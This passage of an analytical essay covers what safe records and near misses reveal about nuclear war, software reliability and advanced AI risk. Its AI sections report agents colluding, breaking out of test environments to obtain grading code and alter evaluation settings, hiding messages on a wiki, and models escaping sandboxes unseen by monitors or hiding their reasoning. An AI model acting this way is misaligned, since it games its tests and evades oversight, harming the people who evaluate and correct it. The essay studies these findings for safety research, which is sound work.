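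Real knowledge of either part can change the estimate much more. If engineers know that 10% of dangerous events become catastrophes, ten near misses raise the estimate from 0.12% to 1.3%, because only the frequency of the events is still unknown. If they know instead that such events occur in 10% of years, additional near misses lower the estimate, from 1.4% after five to 0.8% after ten.

The assumption that α and β are independent also matters. Suppose an analyst thinks that a government is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful government has a dangerous incident in 2% of years, and 5% of its incidents end in war, so its yearly risk of war is 0.1%. A careless government has an incident in 15% of years, and 20% of them end in war, so its yearly risk is 3%. Ten near misses and no war in 80 years are about 4,800 times as likely under a careless government as under a careful one,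 so the analyst's estimate of the yearly risk rises to almost 3%.

But frequent incidents might instead be a sign that people have learned to handle them. Suppose incidents either occur in 10% of years with a lethality of 1%, or occur in 1% of years with a lethality of 50%. The same ten near misses would then favor the first possibility, with an annual risk of 0.1%, while a record without near misses would favor the second, with an annual risk of 0.5%.

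### Which nuclear incidents count

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did. They don't think that war is very informative about the present risk, because only one country had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. Their other cases include wars, crises and false alarms. In 1979 an American technician loaded a training tape showing a missile attack into a computer in operational use. In 1980 a faulty chip set off alerts, and bomber crews prepared to take off.

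*The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (Wildeford, 2022) counts only ten accidental incidents with a real chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. The choice of list barely changes the simple formula's result. Ten near misses in 80 years give a yearly risk of 1.1%, and 59 give 1.2%. (Some of the 59 fall in the same year, but dividing the record into months gives nearly the same yearly figures.) However, the formula treats every incident as equally dangerous, and the serious disagreements are about how close each one came to a nuclear exchange.

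Historians disagree even about the most famous near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the commander ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Other accounts say that Arkhipov calmed the commander down and that a launch was never close. Baum and colleagues note that one survey of the evidence concludes that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while another concludes that none has since 1945. Because of this disagreement, Baum and colleagues decline to estimate a probability.

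Hellman, who has applied engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, compares the record of years without nuclear war to a coin that has landed tails every time. The coin is probably weighted heavily towards tails if every toss fell flat at once, but less heavily if some tosses teetered on edge first, as in a near miss. Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even, which would make that year a very near miss. Taken literally, his odds mean that this one crisis contributed a third to a half of an expected war, or 0.4 to 0.6% a year when spread over 80 years. But they were one participant's judgement, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check them.

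The danger of an incident also depends on where it happens. In January 2018, Hawaii's authorities issued a false warning of a North Korean missile. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives three reasons why the United States didn't overreact: other sensors showed no attack, the warning officers admitted their mistake immediately, and officials thought a North Korean attack unlikely. It contrasts this with a hypothetical false alarm of the same kind in North Korea, where there are fewer sensors, officers might fear the consequences of admitting an error, and leaders had recent reasons to expect an American strike. The outcome in Hawaii is therefore weak evidence that a similar alarm in North Korea would be harmless.

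The lists are also incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect theirs to cover American incidents best, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it closely. American documents generally become public after 25 years, but other nuclear states release less. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found several close calls in the archives. He thought they were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", because they were so hard to find.

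If the hidden incidents resemble the known ones, doubling the number of near misses from 10 to 20 raises the simple estimate only slightly, from 1.12% to 1.16%. Hidden incidents would matter more if governments are most secretive about those that came closest to war. Scouras, who edited a study of the risk of nuclear war, recommends re-examining old close calls as new sources appear. One research centre has done this for the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969.

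### Probability models of nuclear war

Instead of counting whole near misses, researchers can estimate each step on the way to war. Hellman's 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, follows a crisis like the one over Cuba through four steps:

yearly rate of war = (rate of initiating events) × (chance that one becomes a crisis) × (chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use) × (chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war)

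Hellman used history to make rough estimates for the first two steps. He counted three initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of them became a crisis. No crisis has ever reached the last two steps, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. The resulting estimate ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and this 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps. Baum and colleagues think the first two figures needed ranges as well, since slightly different luck could have produced one initiating event or five.

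*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies the danger that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce an accident. In the American system, an initial sign of attack leads to a first conference, which happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, officers call a more serious conference, which happened twice in some of those years and not at all in the others. The United States is not known to have reached the last stage, a conference that brings in the president. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile.

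The model's estimate of the yearly probability of such a launch has a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9%, and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the risk comes from periods of low tension. If leaders would never believe an alarm during those periods, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. As a check, Barrett and colleagues applied the zero-failure bound to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. The bound rules out only yearly risks above about 8%, so it doesn't contradict any of these figures.

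For steps that have never occurred, the model uses the uniform prior. If there have been 30 serious alarms and none reached the president, the formula gives the next alarm a one in 32 chance of doing so. If there had been only ten, the chance would be one in 12. Dividing the number of past alarms by three therefore lowers the estimated danger by only 11%, because each remaining alarm is estimated to be more dangerous. This happens because there is less evidence, and it doesn't mean that preventing future alarms would be nearly useless. It does make the estimate sensitive to old data, since the American command that tracks missile alarms has released no figures on them since the mid-1980s.

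The last step is the least certain. From one known case in which a leader considered a false alarm and didn't launch, the uniform-prior formula gives a one-in-three chance of a launch next time. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weakest here and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to single values.

Other published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events. Wildeford estimates a 28% chance of another accidental incident between 2022 and 2032, and a 5% chance that any given incident escalates. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters.

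| Source | Event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model | A crisis like Cuba becomes a full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | The United States or Russia launches after a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (average) |
| Wildeford | An accidental nuclear exchange | about 0.2% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.38% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |

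The estimates are hard to reconcile, because Barrett and colleagues' median for one route to war between the United States and Russia is more than twice Rethink Priorities' estimate for all routes. The record can't settle the disagreement. The chance of 80 years without such a war is 74% if the yearly risk is 0.38% and 20% if it is 2%, a ratio of less than four to one.

Such a model also covers only the routes somebody thought to include. The National Academies tell analysts to include every class of scenario they can envision, because leaving some out understates the risk. Barrett and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the danger for this reason, although some of their inputs are probably too high.

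Even so, dividing the risk into steps shows what might reduce it. In Barrett and colleagues' model, leaders have very little time to check an apparent attack from a submarine near their coast. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's shores, the model's median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. A count of safe years could not have revealed this option. The comparison is more trustworthy than either figure because many of the same uncertain inputs affect both.

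### How people read near misses

In the near-miss calculation, ten survived events lowered the estimated lethality from 50% to 8% and raised the estimated event rate from 1% to 13%. Someone who notices only how the events ended will feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers make this kind of mistake when they judge a near miss as a success. These managers feel safer and fail to learn from it, even though chance helped to prevent the failure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. A manager can know the official probability of an accident and still become less afraid of it.

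Feeling safer after escaping harm is sometimes reasonable. A homeowner who already knows how often hurricanes come, and whose house has stood through three of them, has some evidence that the house is sturdy. But a falling tree that missed the roof by a metre gives no such evidence, because it didn't test the house.

The way people describe a near miss affects how much risk they take afterward. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the summary of a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this and encourages them to take precautions. With either description, people still need to ask how much of the good outcome was luck.

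Organisations that face rare disasters can't wait for a large sample. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they still learn. One way is to study a single event in more detail, including the decisions people made and their different interpretations of it. Another is to consider "near-histories", which are events that almost happened, and hypothetical events that might have. For example, an airline with very few crashes can learn from the many times two aircraft came too close.

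March and colleagues describe the same ambiguity that appears in the near-miss calculation. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a threat and that pilots can avoid them. Members of an organisation may settle on one interpretation because they need to agree, and that interpretation can be wrong. Imagined histories can also mislead, because the people who invent them choose their probabilities. March and colleagues claim only that organisations with little history have few alternatives to these methods, not that the methods reliably produce true beliefs.

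### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Engineers face the same shortage of evidence when they have to show that a system almost never fails. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

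They ask what a perfect test would prove. Suppose software fails at an unknown constant rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who began with no useful beliefs about the rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds of another thousand without failure. To have even odds of a billion hours, engineers would need to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 identical copies at once would still take 114 years.

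An observer who already believes strongly that a system is reliable needs less testing, but their conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system is required to have a median time to first failure of a million hours, but the test lasts only a thousand. The observer can conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they essentially believed it before the test began.

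Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, and then the hours logged before the repair are no longer a fair test of the current program.

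A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence in a new one. If a development method has produced n products and all succeeded, a uniform prior on the method's success rate gives the next product a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%, even on the generous assumption that the new product is like the old ones.

### What components and indirect evidence can add

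Engineers often calculate the reliability of a mechanical or electronic system from the reliability of its parts, which cost less to test. If two backup units each fail on one demand in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on only one demand in 100 million. Engineers can calculate this rate without running 100 million tests of the complete system.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in software they often aren't. Two teams that write separate programs for the same task may still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each still fails once in 10,000 demands, but both now fail together once in a million, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, using several versions improved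 reliability, but by much less than it would have if failures had been independent. Measuring the dependence directly would require the same impossibly long test.

A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification matches the world, and the proof itself may contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several such sources of evidence can support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but nothing close to a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

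Indirect evidence can help a great deal when the required reliability is more modest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain of a claim about a system. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure, from the design and the way the team built it, that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, but has no opinion about how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail on every demand, so the engineer's judgement alone supports only the conclusion that the overall failure probability is no higher than about 1%.

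Now suppose the system passes 1,000 tests, so it doesn't always fail. Within the engineer's 1% of doubt, the possibility that would now raise the overall estimate most is a failure probability of about one in 900, and even that leaves the estimate at no more than about one in 9,600. The tests alone, with a uniform prior, would have given about one in 1,000. Combining the two helps because the tests rule out the large failure rates that the engineer's claim left open. But 1,000 tests can hardly check a claim of one in 10,000, so if the engineer was overconfident, the combined estimate is too low.

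Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which testers can attempt.

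## What a safe record so far says about more capable AI

The formulas for zero failures and near misses assume that every trial tests the same thing. AI developers replace their systems every few months, so their safety record comes mostly from systems weaker than the next one. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. If Thomas is right, people may count that as ordinary evidence of safety, even though they would not have survived a bad enough catastrophe. It could still be weak evidence, though, because earlier systems may have been unable to cause a catastrophe whatever their aims.

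### A record that good and bad systems would share

Call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it has other aims that it would pursue at their expense. An analyst thinks today's systems are equally likely to be either. Suppose the probability of a clean record is 0.99 if they are aligned, which leaves 1% for accidents and misuse, and 0.95 if they are misaligned. Bayes' rule gives the probability of alignment after a clean record:

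0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

The whole record has raised the analyst's confidence by one percentage point. If misaligned systems had only a 0.10 chance of a clean record, the answer would be very different:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10) = 91%

The two calculations use the same record but differ in what the analyst thinks misaligned systems would have done by now. Let c be the chance that misaligned systems would already have had both the ability and a reason to cause a catastrophe. The probability of a clean record under misalignment is then 0.99 × (1 − c), and the record multiplies the odds of alignment by 1/(1 − c). A c of 4% gives the first result, and a c of 90% gives the second.

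Adding more systems to the record may not help. Suppose developers have released 1,000 harmless models. An analyst starts with even odds that the models are aligned and is 96% sure that none of them was capable of a catastrophe. Even if all 1,000 were misaligned, they had at least a 96% chance of doing no more harm than aligned ones, so the analyst's confidence in alignment can't rise above about 51%. Someone who treated the models as independent evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.99/0.95 for each one, would reach odds of about 8 × 10^17 to one. Multiplying the failure rates of two backup programs that share a weakness is the same mistake.

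A misaligned system might also be able to do harm and choose to wait. If the analyst divides misalignment into an impulsive kind and a patient kind, a clean record affects them differently:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a clean record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 50% | 0.99 | 65.3% |
| Misaligned, acts at the first chance | 25% | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| Misaligned, waits until it would succeed | 25% | 0.95 | 31.4% |

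The record counts heavily against impulsive misalignment, but the patient kind has become slightly more probable than it was at the start.

Researchers who think well of current models can therefore still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true, RohanS is about 80% confident that it will stay true up to early superintelligence, which gives a probability of about 72% that both claims hold. Even if both hold, RohanS believes that the existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10%, because of what AIs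 might do on the few remaining inputs. In the same exchange, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. People with no power usually do as they are told, so their obedience is poor evidence of what they would do with power.

### The first attempt that has to work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this gap makes alignment unlike most engineering. Developers can try an alignment method on weak AIs, watch it fail and improve it. Eventually they must rely on it for an AI that could overpower humanity, and if it fails then, nobody will be able to fix it. Earlier trials can't fully reproduce that situation, because no earlier AI had a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after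 launch.

People often call this the "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first time AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- One AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- A group of AIs could take over by coordinating, and would be able to coordinate.
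- Many AIs could disempower humanity by seeking power within a short period, without coordinating.
- Many AIs could do the same over a long period.

Developers might avoid some of these situations. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. If they succeed, the first kind of critical try would never happen. The other kinds are harder to avoid if superhuman AIs work throughout the economy, since many of them might misbehave at the same time for the same reason.

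The danger continues after AI passes once, so the word "first" can mislead. If ten successive generations of AI each have the ability to take over, and each independently has a 95% chance of not using it, the chance that all ten refrain is about 60%. The AIs can make many other mistakes and still pass, as long as they don't take over.

Testers can offer an AI a fake opportunity to do something terrible and see whether the AI takes it. This works less well if the AI can tell that the opportunity is fake. Suppose a misaligned model recognises 80% of such tests and behaves well whenever it does. An aligned model is then at most 1.25 times as likely to pass a test as the misaligned one, so a single pass is weak evidence of alignment. Passing twenty varied tests could be strong evidence, but if the same clue reveals that they are all fake, the last 19 passes add almost nothing. OpenAI's *How we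 measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem, known as evaluation awareness, and whether test results carry over to real use.

### Growth in small steps

The critical-try argument is weaker if AI capabilities grow gradually. The first AI able to do irreparable damage would then closely resemble earlier ones that could do serious but repairable damage, and developers would have had years of smaller failures to learn from.

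Having more generations of AI before the critical one could make a warning much more likely. Suppose developers are using a flawed alignment method, and each earlier generation has a 30% chance of failing in a visible, survivable way. The chance of at least one warning is 30% with one earlier generation and 96% with nine. If developers repair the underlying cause after only half of these failures, the chance that they repair it at least once in nine generations is still 77%.

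Both figures depend on each generation having a separate chance to reveal the flaw. A patient AI would reveal nothing until the end, however many generations came before it. Repairs can also hide a flaw instead of removing it. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) expects companies under commercial pressure to find "cheap tricks" that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar conditions. Halberstadt still supports prosaic alignment, which means making do with methods that suit today's kind of AI, because these methods might last long enough for AI to solve the harder theoretical problem. As evidence, Halberstadt cites an AI aligned only by these methods that proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. This is good evidence that the methods allow useful research, but a model working on a proof has little opportunity to take over anything, so c is small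 for this case too.

Society's defences also affect how much damage a failure does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

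If they are right, the critical level of capability depends on how well a country is defended. An AI that could permanently disable a badly protected country might cause only a serious but temporary emergency in one with secure computers, working backups and officials who can act without AI. Better defences would therefore give developers more generations of AI in which failure is survivable. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an AI far more capable than people would get past such defences, and that nobody has tested them against one. The disagreement is partly about how far AI will surpass human ability, and how fast.

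Recent evidence on speed partly supports both sides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. Its June 2026 evaluation found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, which is what gradual growth would produce. But the trend is steep, and small steps give much less warning if many of them happen within a few months. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress then accelerates until it reaches superintelligence. More research labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power holding it back, though such a shortage might still appear later.

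### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

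The incident was a near miss for oversight in particular, because some of the agents changed part of the system meant to evaluate them. They didn't end anyone's ability to investigate or correct them, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It is harder to judge how close the incident came to a catastrophe. Agents that try to find out how they are being scored may be a long way from agents that try to gain permanent control. As with the nuclear incidents, people who agree that it happened can disagree about how many more steps a catastrophe would have required.

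*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), a sceptical article on the technology site Techdirt, describes three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions. Moody objects to the word "rogue" as one of the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that obscure more important issues. In one of the incidents, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. Companies have probably had other near misses that they haven't disclosed, so the list of AI near misses is probably incomplete, like the list of nuclear ones.

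People also disagree about the causes. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after its own models had attacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, an explanation it later backed away from. Correcting a setting prevents the same accident from happening again, but if the agents' aims were part of the cause, more capable agents may cause trouble even in a correctly configured environment. Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck.

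The incident is evidence against the view that agents will reliably stay within their instructions. It is much weaker evidence in the argument about critical tries, because both sides expected something like it. Those who expect gradual growth predicted survivable failures before any fatal one, and Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that weak AIs would cause no trouble. How people respond to such an incident is better evidence in that argument.

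Agents in a cyber evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of this work. AISI had learned from a failure it survived, as the gradual view predicts people will. But tighter internet controls and closer monitoring restrict agents without changing what they try to do.

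### Low risk because of low ability

Anthropic publishes estimates of the danger from its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models deployed in summer 2025 taking misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

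Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm without being noticed. It also relies on the claim that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This second claim is inferred from a clean record, so its strength depends on what earlier models would have done if they had been misaligned. If they would have behaved just as well, perhaps because they were too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, the record is very little evidence for the claim. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

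METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

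The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Their judgement corresponds to the 0.95 case. A model can pose little danger because it is weak, and that same weakness makes its good behaviour poor evidence about a stronger successor. A safety argument based on weakness also stops holding once the model is no longer weak, so people need to know when that happens.

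It is becoming difficult to tell how capable new models are. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Relying partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models can cross that threshold unnoticed, gradual growth in capabilities may not provide the warnings that some people are relying on.

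Records of misuse can have gaps too. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. If a screening program isn't working, a lack of alerts is no evidence that nobody made dangerous requests.

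### When monitors miss more

Monitors help show whether weak models are behaving well or just not getting caught. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might get worse.

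By December, AISI had measured the properties that let monitors catch AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

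In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do. A monitor checked their actions but had no access to their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The most recent model AISI tested, whose developer it didn't name, reached 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

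A change of this size makes a quiet log weaker evidence that no escape was attempted. Suppose the monitor never raises false alarms. If an escape attempt has a 15% chance of going unnoticed, a log without alarms is nearly seven times as likely after no attempt as after one. At 45%, it is only about twice as likely. The experiment doesn't measure how often models try to escape in ordinary use, so these ratios aren't an estimate of the real danger. They show how quickly a clean log can lose its value as evidence without looking any different. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than ever because developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

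### Evidence that would separate the views

More years without a catastrophe will persuade few people on either side, since both sides can explain them. Some evidence that is more useful is available before anyone takes a critical risk.

Researchers can test audits by planting misalignment in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what was planted can find it. If the auditors miss it one time in ten, we might estimate that an ordinary model that is misaligned has about a 10% chance of passing an audit. A clean audit would then raise the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 91%, as in the second calculation. This assumes that natural misalignment is no harder to find than the planted kind, but a patient and capable model might hide its aims better than anything researchers know how to plant.

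Another approach is to check whether fixes last. Developers could record in advance which failures they expect in the next generation, fix the causes in the present one, and then compare their predictions with what happens. The case for gradual learning gets stronger if the fixes keep working through large jumps in capability. If old failures return in each generation in less noticeable forms, the record supports Yudkowsky and Soares, even if none of the failures is serious. The same comparison would show whether capabilities improve on trend or in leaps, provided the tests are hard enough to measure them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements are getting harder.

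Evidence that a model knowingly passed up a real opportunity to cause severe harm would be even better, because it would raise c. But developers can collect that evidence only by letting a model have such an opportunity, which they want to avoid until they have the evidence.

The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, hopes to get round this by studying a model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to watch structure form in a model during training and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. In principle the method doesn't require any observed catastrophes, so it could apply to behaviour that no test has triggered. Winer presents the plan as a hope, and the group still has to develop the estimators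 it needs.

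## Learning when one mistake cannot be undone

Developers benefit from survivable failures because they can try again, and learning algorithms rely even more on repeated attempts. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring the highest rewards. Most of the theory assumes either that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody will reset it afterwards.

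### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows what goes wrong without that assumption, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent can take one of two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to a high reward in every later round and the other to a low reward, and the choice cannot be reversed. Everything the agent has seen before it acts is equally probable whichever action leads to Heaven, so its evidence has a likelihood ratio of one. It can learn which action is which only by taking one, and by then it can no longer use the answer.

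Choosing at random doesn't help. An agent with a 70% chance of going left has a 30% chance of ending up in Hell in one of the two possible worlds and a 70% chance in the other. Whatever percentage it uses, its chance of reaching Hell is at least 50% in one of them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee avoiding every trap, a state that causes a permanent loss whatever the agent does next.

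Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of a comparison policy. They usually require the average regret per round to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner can meet this standard while making any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare, even if one of them is fatal. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the risk per round is only one in a million but the agent has to survive a million rounds, its chance is still about 37%. For the total risk to approach zero, the risk per round has to shrink faster than the number of rounds grows.

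### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality, a more lenient standard, requires only that the agent eventually do as well as any agent could from its situation at that point. An agent in Hell meets this standard immediately, since no action there would earn more. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent guaranteed to meet this standard in every computable environment will, with probability one, eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction even if it tries.

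In the proof, an agent has tried a plan nine times with poor results. In one possible world, the tenth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. That world has produced the same observations as the real one so far, so the agent can't rule it out. An agent that has to do well in every possible world must therefore try the plan again, and the same argument applies after the tenth failure and the hundredth. The agent ends up trying every plan over and over, including plans that could destroy it. If such a plan is fatal 1% of the time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world gives near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

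As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, and worried that never trying might mean missing out for life. A sensible person accepts that risk of missing out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable explanations of its observations by Bayes' rule, may accept it too. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because at some point it may decide that more exploration isn't worth the danger. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

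### Resets, safe policies and mentors

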